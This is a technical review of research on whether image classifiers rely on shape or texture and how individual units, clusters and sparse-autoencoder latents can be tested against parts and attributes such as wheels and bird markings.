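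Geirhos and colleagues first tested each cue separately. They took 160 photographs of objects on a white background and made greyscale copies, black silhouettes and edge drawings. They also collected 48 images of textures. Four networks recognised nearly all the greyscale and texture images. They did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings. The networks may have done worse because they need texture, or because networks trained on photographs often fail on any unfamiliar kind of image.

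The main experiment therefore used images that look more like photographs but contain contradictory cues. Geirhos and colleagues made them by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until its deep activations match those of one picture and the correlations between its activation maps match those of another. Using a cat photograph for the first and a close-up of elephant skin for the second produces a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 classes. Human participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 class icons.

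An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match each cue, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG16. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top prediction was an Indian elephant, and none of its top three predictions was a kind of cat.

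This preference is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached 62.2 per cent without paintings by distorting the colours of the training photographs, adding blur and noise, using larger crops and training for longer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

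Hermann and colleagues also reported the shape and texture answers separately. Their standard ResNet-50 assigned 11.7 per cent of the images to the shape class and 48.4 per cent to the texture class, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 per cent. It assigned the other 39.9 per cent to neither class, and the formula excludes these images.

### Cue suppression

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises how the cue-conflict images were made. The texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline. This is almost unavoidable for man-made objects, because Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, as its "texture". Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more area than the shape. And the icons participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged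 them to answer by shape.

Burgert and colleagues also think that the experiment asks the wrong question. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two contradictory cues without needing it in ordinary photographs. They therefore weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains:

- Patch shuffling cuts the image into square tiles and rearranges them at random. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. Surface patterns survive inside the tiles.
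- Bilateral filtering replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in colour. This smooths fine patterns such as fur but leaves strong edges mostly intact.
- Greyscale conversion removes the colour.

The test set had 50 photographs from each of the same 16 classes, and 20 people took part. This time they chose from a list of class names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model that learned by matching photographs with captions:

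| Observer or network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
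| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A ResNet-50 with basic training keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy when filtering reduces texture, but only 28 per cent when shuffling disrupts local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture keeps 62 per cent of its accuracy in the shuffling test, and CLIP almost matches people.

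In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the tiles of the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, so a wheel 60 pixels across can fit inside one. The tiles of the 6-by-6 grid are only about 37 pixels wide, so the same wheel is always split up. A network that depends on shapes the size of parts should produce a steep drop between the two grids, as seen here, but the drop does not show that these shapes are parts with names.

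However, the comparison between texture and shape is less even than it looks in the table. On Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter left about half of the fine variation in the images (0.52, where 1 is the original), whereas the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure (0.18). A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because the shuffling was more thorough. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the tiles meet, and these edges aren't part of any object. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the leftover cues and the artefacts. They also point out that some modern training methods resemble the alterations in the test.

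The results also depend on the task. Removing colour generally did more damage to ResNet-50s trained on medical images than it did with everyday photographs, and reducing texture did more damage to those trained on aerial and satellite images.

### Testing each cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that style transfer mixes the cues. When they tested people on cue-conflict images, participants correctly named the shape in 78 per cent of the images but the texture in only 42 per cent. If one cue is much harder to recognise than the other, a preference for the easier one is weak evidence of how an observer normally uses them.

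Their second objection is that the formula doesn't measure how sensitive a network is to either cue. A network that classifies 8 per cent of the images by shape and 2 per cent by texture has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that classifies 80 per cent by shape and 20 per cent by texture, although the second is ten times as sensitive to both cues. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at using texture, without becoming any better at using shape.

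The third problem is that the benchmark ignores most of the classes a network can choose from. Rabbits are not among the benchmark's 16 classes, so if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, its answer counts as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, convolutional networks identified the shape in an average of 4 per cent of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent.

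Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. For the shape images, they separate the object from its background, blur its surface and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearrange them. The benchmark has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each class has 300 source photographs, for a total of 6,000. People identified 99 per cent of the shape images and 87 per cent of the texture images.

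To score a network, Kim and colleagues rank all its classes by their scores and find the position $r_i$ of the correct class for each image $i$. The sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of both sensitivities gives a shape preference. This is still a ratio, but readers can now see the two sensitivities as well.

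A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues also compared 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so a model can become more sensitive to shape without becoming less sensitive to texture. Among newer designs, two transformers that combine local information in stages (Swin and CMT) were more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformer.

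Kim and colleagues tested REFINED-BIAS by checking whether its results matched their expectations. They expected four types of training to increase shape preference and a fifth, which makes networks resistant to tiny malicious changes in the pixels, to have no effect. The results matched all five expectations, while on the cue-conflict benchmark the fifth type produced the largest increase in shape preference. This check is reasonable, but it assumes that the expectations are correct. If resistance to malicious changes does make a network rely more on shape, the cue-conflict benchmark correctly detected an increase.

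The choice of classes is a further limitation. Shape and texture sensitivity are measured on different objects, so a preference near one half does not mean a network uses both cues equally to recognise a car. When Kim and colleagues added classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the results became mixed and statistically insignificant. Cars would be similarly difficult because their metal surfaces carry little information about the class.

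### Where the three studies disagree

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network can recognise a cat by its outline alone or by its fur alone, but goes by the fur whenever the two conflict. Its shape bias would be zero in the cue-conflict test. In the suppression test, it would lose no accuracy when either cue was missing, because the other would be enough. REFINED-BIAS would score it as highly sensitive to both. The 80 per cent that Burgert and colleagues measured without most of the texture is therefore compatible with the 22.1 per cent shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues found.

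Burgert's and Kim's groups both deny that the cue-conflict images isolate shape and texture, so neither accepts a low shape bias as proof of a general bias towards texture. Kim's group also criticises the suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture. When they applied the test to their 32 networks, it did not consistently show the increase in shape preference they expected from shape-focused training.

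The three studies also define shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any image region with uniform statistics as a texture, so a wall of stacked wheels would be a texture even though each wheel has a shape. Burgert and colleagues include the shapes of parts in local shape. Kim and colleagues use "shape" only for structures that do not repeat across the object. A network that recognises cars by their wheels could therefore count as texture-biased or shape-biased, depending on how the experimenters presented the wheels.

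### From the classifier to the unit

Even a perfect measurement of how much a classifier relies on shape and texture would not determine what one of its units responds to. Suppose the car score is 0.2 times the total of a unit that responds to the shape of wheels, plus 0.8 times the total of a unit that responds to rubber. Each unit has a total of 10 on an ordinary car, so the score is 10. Giving the wheels a fur surface reduces the rubber unit's total to zero and the score to 2. The classifier depends mostly on texture, but the wheel-shape unit still detects shape. Similarly, in a classifier that depends mostly on shape, a unit called a wheel detector could be responding to rubber.

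Real networks contain information about shape that their decisions hardly use. Hermann and colleagues froze two networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on a layer's activations to identify the shape or the texture of the cue-conflict images. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it identified the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. From ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. In both networks, the layers after that provided less shape information. The classifier used all the units of a layer together, so these results do not show that any single unit responds to shape.

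Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, came closer to testing single units by using pairs of images. They made several versions of each photograph, each with a different artificial texture. Two versions of the same photograph form a same-shape pair, and two different photographs with the same artificial texture form a same-texture pair. A unit encodes shape if its activations on the two images are strongly correlated across many same-shape pairs, and texture if they are strongly correlated across many same-texture pairs.

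Islam and colleagues estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 encode shape and 692 encode texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture, so even the shape-biased network had a large share of texture units.

These numbers are estimates from a formula that divides up the layer according to its total correlations, not counts of individually tested units. The method also defines shape very broadly, since two versions of a photograph share the background layout and the position of every part as well as the object's outline. A BagNet with a receptive field of 9 pixels, which covers only tiny fragments of an outline at a time, still had an estimated 276 shape units.

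Another of their results shows why overlap with a mask is weak evidence about shape. They trained a small network to draw an object's outline using only the most texture-specific or only the most shape-specific units of the ImageNet network. The texture units gave better outlines. This makes sense because a unit that fires wherever there is fur will fire all over a cat and stop at its edge.

### Drawing images for a single unit

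To test a single unit, researchers can draw the images from scratch and control every property. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this for units in InceptionV1, the same design as GoogLeNet, which had a shape bias of only 31.2 per cent in the cue-conflict test. Many of the photographs that activated one of these units most strongly were of clocks, so it could easily have been mistaken for a clock detector.

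Cammarata and colleagues showed the unit simple drawings of curves, and its activation reached 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They varied the orientation and radius of the curves and plotted the activation for each combination. The unit responded most strongly to a particular orientation, but it responded across a wide range of radii. Changing the colour and filling in the shape made little difference to the activation.

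To rule out that the unit responds to any line with the right orientation, they also drew angles made of two straight lines and rounded the corner in steps until the angle became a curve. The unit responded weakly to the sharp angles, when one of the lines lay along its preferred curve, and more strongly with each step towards a smooth arc. These drawings are much better evidence for a shape detector than a set of consistent photographs, because the clocks, their colours and their surroundings were absent. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), set the weights of artificial curve units by hand and found that they responded to the same drawings roughly as the learned ones did.

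In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so one drawing of a wheel would not be enough to test a wheel unit.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, had already tested AlexNet with drawn shapes from experiments on monkeys' brains. They showed the network 51 white shapes on black, in up to eight rotations, for 362 images in total. For each unit, they fitted a model in which the response depends on how sharply the shape's boundary curves at a certain angle around its centre. One second-layer unit responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, and the model's predictions correlated with the unit's activations at 0.78.

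Two baselines support this result. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's activations across the 362 images, the correlation was below 0.07 for 99 per cent of units. In an untrained network, only 14 per cent of units exceeded 0.5, and none reached the highest values of the trained network. The white shapes have no texture or colour, so they cannot explain the preferences through those cues. But the test does not show how the same units would respond if a texture were added. In AlexNet's last three layers, the range of activations was also only a third to a half as wide for the shapes as for photographs.

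A unit's sensitivity to position can also help distinguish a shape detector from a texture detector. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two units in a network called VGG-19. One responds to a dark grid regardless of the position or rotation of its lines, which is typical of a texture detector. The other responds to a circular feature only in the lower half of its receptive field. Most units in the early and middle layers fall between these extremes.

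### Changing one cue of a prototype

The same approach works for the prototypes of ProtoPNet, the network that classifies birds by comparing patches with stored examples. A prototype that shows a bird's red feet could represent the shape of the feet or just their colour. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) made five altered versions of every photograph. They changed the hues in the first, weakened the colours in the second and lowered the contrast in the third. They distorted shapes in the fourth by shifting the pixels along a wave, and smoothed away texture in the fifth with a noise filter.

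Let $g_k$ be the similarity between a prototype and photograph $k$, and $\hat{g}_{i,k}$ the similarity after alteration $i$, measured at the same place in the image. The local importance of the altered cue is the drop $g_k - \hat{g}_{i,k}$. The global importance averages this drop over the training photographs and gives more weight to those that matched the prototype well:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\sum_k (g_k - \hat{g}_{i,k})\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

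The weights matter because a photograph without red feet has little similarity to lose. Suppose one photograph has a similarity of 4 and loses 2, and another has a similarity of 1 and loses 0.1. The weighted importance is (2 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 5 = 1.62, compared with a plain average of 1.05.

For the red-feet prototype, hue was the most important cue and shape mattered little. The test photographs that matched it best included birds of other species with red feet. Hue had little importance for another prototype that seemed to show a red eye, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. In both cases, Nauta and colleagues corrected the label that most people would have given the prototype from its picture.

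To make the five alterations comparable, Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each so that all five changed the network's internal vectors by the same average amount. If the network is generally very sensitive to hue, the hue change will be smaller, so the importance scores can show that one prototype depends more on hue than another does, but not that the network as a whole depends more on hue than on shape. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the noise filter may also affect shape. They also report that scores from training and test photographs do not differ significantly, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally mean that the scores do differ.

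Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address the same ambiguity differently, by showing several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but have different shapes, a viewer can infer that colour is the common feature. Having several patches makes the label easier to guess, but viewers cannot use them to test the guess, as they can with an altered photograph.

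### A test for the wheel unit

A test of the wheel unit can combine these methods. The table shows what four kinds of unit should do on six images. The last kind needs a wheel's shape and a rubber surface together:

| Image | Wheel shape | Rubber texture | Dark colour | Shape and rubber together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car wheel | high | high | high | high |
| Wheel painted white, with tread visible | high | high | low | high |
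| Wheel made of pale wood | high | low | low | low |
| Flat, square sheet of black tyre tread | low | high | high | low |
| Plain black square | low | low | high | low |
| Thin grey outline of a wheel on white | high | low | low | low |

The recolouring has to change brightness as well as hue. Changing the hue has almost no effect on a black tyre, because black and grey have no hue, so a hue test like Nauta and colleagues' could miss a unit that responds to darkness. For coloured rims, *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) offers a more complete method, which is to show a unit the same stimulus in every whole-number hue and plot the activations as a curve. A flat curve would mean that hue doesn't affect the unit's activation.

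The last column of the table explains why testing each cue separately is not enough. A unit that needs both shape and rubber responds to neither the outline nor the sheet of tread, and so might seem to respond to nothing about wheels. It is better to combine two shapes with two surfaces. Suppose two units have these average activations:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber wheel | 10 | 10 |
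| Wooden wheel | 8 | 1 |
| Rubber square | 2 | 1 |
| Wooden square | 1 | 0 |

Changing the square to a wheel raises unit A's response by 8 on rubber and 7 on wood. Shape matters about equally on both surfaces, so unit A is mainly a shape detector. The same change raises unit B's response by 9 on rubber but only 1 on wood, so unit B detects rubber wheels specifically.

With larger sets of shapes and textures, one can summarise the results in a single number. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses such an index for models of brain cells in monkeys:

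$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{shape}} - \sigma_{\text{texture}}}{\sigma_{\text{shape}} + \sigma_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a cell's responses across the images of each set. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 3 across shapes and 1 across textures, the index is 0.5. But a unit that responds only to triangles could have the same index, so one still has to check that wheels are among the shapes it prefers. The set should therefore include near misses, such as plates, which are round but have no spokes, and square frames with spokes.

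Each image should appear in many sizes, positions and small rotations because of the fragility that Cammarata and colleagues found. Showing the same images to an untrained copy of the network gives a chance baseline.

A strong response to the outlines would be good evidence that the unit responds to shape. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because a line drawing is very unlike the training photographs and may fail to activate the earlier layers that the unit depends on. Photographs of real objects that separate shape from texture and colour, such as wooden cartwheels and rubber conveyor belts, avoid this problem.

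## When a part is represented by many units together

A test of single units can find no wheel detector even in a network that represents wheels perfectly well, because the information may lie in a pattern across several units. Suppose a layer has only four units but has to represent six parts, and each part activates a different pair:

| Part | Units that fire |
|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 and 2 |
| Ear | 1 and 3 |
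| Beak | 1 and 4 |
| Window | 2 and 3 |
| Leg | 2 and 4 |
| Wing | 3 and 4 |

Unit 1 fires on every wheel, but if all the parts are equally common, only a third of its firings are on wheels. Its top images would be a mix of wheels, ears and beaks. The next layer can still identify wheels without error. If each unit has an activation of 1 when it fires, the next layer can add the activations of units 1 and 2 and subtract 1.5, which gives a positive number only when both fire. The code fails when parts overlap, because a wheel and a wing at the same position activate all four units, and so do an ear and a leg. The next layer can't distinguish the two pairs, so the code works only if few parts occur at any one position.

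Polysemantic units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks encode more features than they have units by making features share units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises this hypothesis and criticises Network Dissection for testing only single units.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues combined about 19 units per part, but they pooled the detections, so it was enough for any one unit to fire. In the example above, pooling units 1 and 2 gives a detector that fires on five of the six parts. A method that detects when units fire together would find the wheel.

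### Clusters of activation patterns

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described an early method of this kind in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. They used a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and analysed one kind of vehicle at a time. At each position of a layer's grid, the activations of all the units form a vector, with 512 numbers in the layer they used most. They scaled every vector to length 1 and grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They then merged similar clusters, which left 176 for cars. They called the clusters "visual concepts".

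A cluster becomes a part detector if one counts a detection wherever the vector is close enough to its centre. Wang and colleagues tested this on PASCAL3D+, which marks a few keypoints on each vehicle, and on ImageNetPart, a set of more densely annotated parts that they made themselves. For keypoints they also trained a supervised classifier on the same vectors. The table gives the mean average precision in per cent, using the best unit or cluster for each part:

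| Vehicle | Keypoints: unit | Keypoints: cluster | Keypoints: supervised | Dense parts: unit | Dense parts: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

Clusters beat single units for every vehicle. A larger choice of candidates doesn't explain this, because even 64 clusters did slightly better on car keypoints than the best of the 512 units (40 per cent against 38). When the vectors were not scaled, the result for 512 clusters fell from 48 to 35 per cent, which is worse than single units. The relative sizes of the activations, rather than their overall strength, therefore seem to identify a part.

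Car wheels are a poor example of the problem because the best single unit already detected them with an average precision of 86 per cent, compared with 92 for the best cluster and 97 for the supervised classifier. For headlights, the figures were 38, 41 and 76. The layer contains plenty of information about headlights, but no single unit or cluster isolates it.

The test was also lenient. Wang and colleagues cropped each photograph to a vehicle of known type, so false alarms on other objects didn't count, and a detection could be 56 pixels off and still count as correct in a crop whose short side was 224. Some of the "parts" in ImageNetPart are views or patches, such as "front bumper and ground", and these suit a method that groups similar-looking patches. Even so, many clusters did not correspond to one part. Some responded to both side and front windows, and others to sky behind aeroplanes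 or to railway tracks.

K-means is also restricted because it assigns each position to exactly one cluster. A position that contains a tyre, some bodywork and a wet road cannot be assigned to a separate cluster for each.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets several features be active at once. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the plain version. Let $x$ be a vector of activations from the network. The encoder turns it into a longer vector of latents $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

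$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most latents to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space. The autoencoder might rebuild the activation vector at a wheel as three times a "wheel" direction plus one times a "road" direction, even if no single unit responds only to wheels.

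Other versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per image across a batch, so a complicated image can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct $x$ on its own.

The choice of $x$ determines whether latents can be compared with part masks. An autoencoder trained on the patch vectors of a vision transformer gives each latent an activation map, which can be compared with the masks. One trained on the class token gives each latent a single number per image, with no location. Olson and colleagues used class tokens and found that 479 of 491,520 latents matched a category in the WordNet hierarchy almost exactly. Only six of 491,520 random directions did so, and none of the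 original 61,440 units did. The latents fit named categories better than the units did, but the categories were whole objects, such as whales, rather than parts.

### How a part's label can go wrong

The loss does not refer to parts or to human concepts, and the pressure to keep few latents active can make a latent harder to label clearly.

Merging is the easiest to calculate. Suppose wheels and road always appear together at the same strength, their directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at right angles, and every decoder direction has length 1. Rebuilding $d_1 + d_2$ with two separate latents requires an activation of 1 from each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with the direction $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the vector equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. This merged latent fires on every wheel in the dataset, so it looks like a wheel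 detector unless it is tested on a wheel without a road, such as one hanging on a workshop wall.

Absorption reduces a latent's coverage. If buses have their own latent, its direction can include the contribution of a bus's wheels, so the autoencoder no longer has to activate the wheel latent on buses. The wheel latent's top images still show only wheels, but the latent misses the wheels on buses. Splitting divides one concept among several latents, for instance one for spoked wheels seen from the side and another for lorry wheels. Each may be highly exclusive, but none has enough coverage to be labelled "wheel".

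All of this can happen even when reconstruction error is low. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

### Matching latents to bird attributes

Klotz and colleagues ran the most thorough test of vision autoencoders against human labels. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. The labels were the 312 attributes that CUB records for each bird, such as "bill shape: cone" or "upperparts colour: brown", and the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

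They count a latent as on if its activation is above zero. Let $P$ be a latent's exclusivity for a given attribute and $R$ its coverage, both expressed as fractions. Simple matching picks the latent with the highest $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ for that attribute.

To allow for splitting, Klotz and colleagues also build small groups of latents. The procedure picks the best latent, removes the images it explains, picks the latent that best fits the remaining images, and stops when another latent would no longer raise the F1 of the group. The group counts as on if any member is on, which is a logical OR. (Their formula for the final score prints the symbol for AND, but the algorithm uses OR.) They choose each latent by

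$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

usually with $\beta = 0.5$, which gives exclusivity more weight than coverage. A latent that misses many images is acceptable because others can fill in, but its false alarms stay in the group for good.

Suppose there are 12 photographs and the birds in numbers 1 to 6 have striped bellies:

| Latent | Photographs on which it fires | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
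| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| D | 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Simple matching chooses C, which may well detect stripes anywhere on the bird. The greedy procedure starts with A, because it has the highest F0.5. Photographs 4, 5 and 6 remain, and B fits them best. Together, A and B fire on photographs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which include five of the six striped bellies and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.83. D is the only latent that fires on the remaining photograph, 6, but adding it would add four false alarms and lower the F1 to 0.71, so the procedure stops.

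The OR suits a concept that has split into kinds, as here. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a different case, in which "striped belly" has split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. An OR of these two latents cannot isolate striped bellies. If 90 of 100 photographs show a belly, 40 show stripes somewhere and 20 show a striped belly, the OR of two perfect latents fires on at least 90 photographs, and at most 22 per cent of those show a striped belly. An AND would do better but would still fire on a bird with striped wings and a plain belly, because latents from a class token have no position.

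Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did for all four designs, and scores levelled off at about three latents per group. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a part in ordinary photographs because of a coincidence in the dataset. If every blue jay has a blue crown, a latent that detects blue jays will fire on many blue crowns. For this sort of reason, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations of vision models should be testable in controlled experiments.

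Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) broke the coincidence in *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 generated pictures of 33 bird species. Each picture has one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw the usual bird even when asked for such a change, so Bader and colleagues generated two pictures in parallel from the same starting noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that has the desired crown. At each early step, they averaged the two predictions wherever they were similar, and they reduced this averaging until the pictures developed separately. For each combination of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident of the attribute. People then checked samples.

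They used the pictures to test concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a list of named attributes and then use that list to predict the class. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, such a model still listed exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Its "blue crown" output would pass a test on real photographs of blue jays, although it evidently depends on the species and not on the crown.

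SUB does not show the same bird before and after a change, so Klotz and colleagues built pairs of images that do. For synCUB, they gave an image-editing model a real photograph and a reference photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. The model changes only that attribute in the first photograph, for example from a solid to a striped belly. synCUB uses SUB's 33 species and starts from SUB's list of 45 candidate attributes, and 2,933 pairs remained after checking. For synCOCO, the editing model removes one kind of object from a scene, and this produced 2,534 usable pairs.

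Their score then measures whether the matched latents switch as they should. Let $m_{\text{add}}$ be 1 if any latent matched to the added attribute is on, and 0 otherwise, and define $m_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the removed attribute. With $x$ for the original image and $\hat{x}$ now for the edited one, the score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}, \quad \text{where } \Delta = \text{the average of } m(\hat{x}) - m(x) \text{ over all pairs.}$$

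Suppose 100 birds change from a solid belly to a striped one. The "striped" latents turn on in 40 pairs and turn off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. The "solid" latents turn off in 30 pairs and turn on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20. The score is 0.55, out of a maximum of 2. Latents that never change score zero, and latents that flip at random score zero on average. For synCOCO, only the removal counts, so the maximum is 1.

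### Larger dictionaries and untrained ones

Klotz and colleagues found that the similarity measure barely separates trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and that two other popular scores also did badly in this check. The score for how well single latents predict attributes was nearly the same for trained and untrained autoencoders on the birds, though not on COCO. The score for whether similar images stay similar after encoding was higher for the untrained autoencoder. The score on edited pairs, by contrast, dropped almost to zero for the untrained autoencoder on both datasets.

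The best dictionary size also differed between matching and editing. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP, the match with CUB's attributes improved up to 2,048 latents, after correcting for the better matches a larger dictionary gets by chance. The response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. This may be because a large dictionary splits "striped belly" into latents for particular striped species. As a group, these latents match the real photographs well, but none of them activates when stripes are edited onto a species that doesn't normally have them.

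For BatchTopK and Matryoshka on the same birds, the two scores instead rose and fell together, and with DINOv2 the decline at large sizes was much milder. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for their setting. But CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and they report signs of overfitting in the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, so the best size may well differ for an autoencoder trained on more images.

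All the autoencoders matched the attributes much less well than supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the original vectors with the attribute labels. As with the headlights in Wang and colleagues' study, the vectors contain the information, but an unsupervised method doesn't isolate it in a few pieces.

### What the edits can and cannot prove

The edits clearly improve on matching because they keep the species, pose and background the same. In one large TopK dictionary, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. If the latent responds to the tennis court, it will stay active after the editor removes the ball, and the score will show that the match was wrong.

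It is less certain how much else an edit changes. In a blind check of synCUB, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent of the pairs that an automatic filter had accepted, and Klotz and colleagues estimate the remaining error among those pairs at roughly 10 per cent. The reviewers also rejected 20.7 per cent of the pairs that the filter had flagged as doubtful. The original review had removed only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs, so a fair number of bad edits probably remain among them. An editing model may also leave faint traces across the image. Repainting a belly with its existing pattern would give a baseline for these traces.

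Klotz and colleagues also measured changes in the groups of latents matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave alone. These groups switched on or off 21 per cent of the time on synCUB and 12 per cent on synCOCO, which they describe as low. The rate for the birds in synCUB seems substantial, although some switching is expected because attributes such as "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" can share a latent for yellow.

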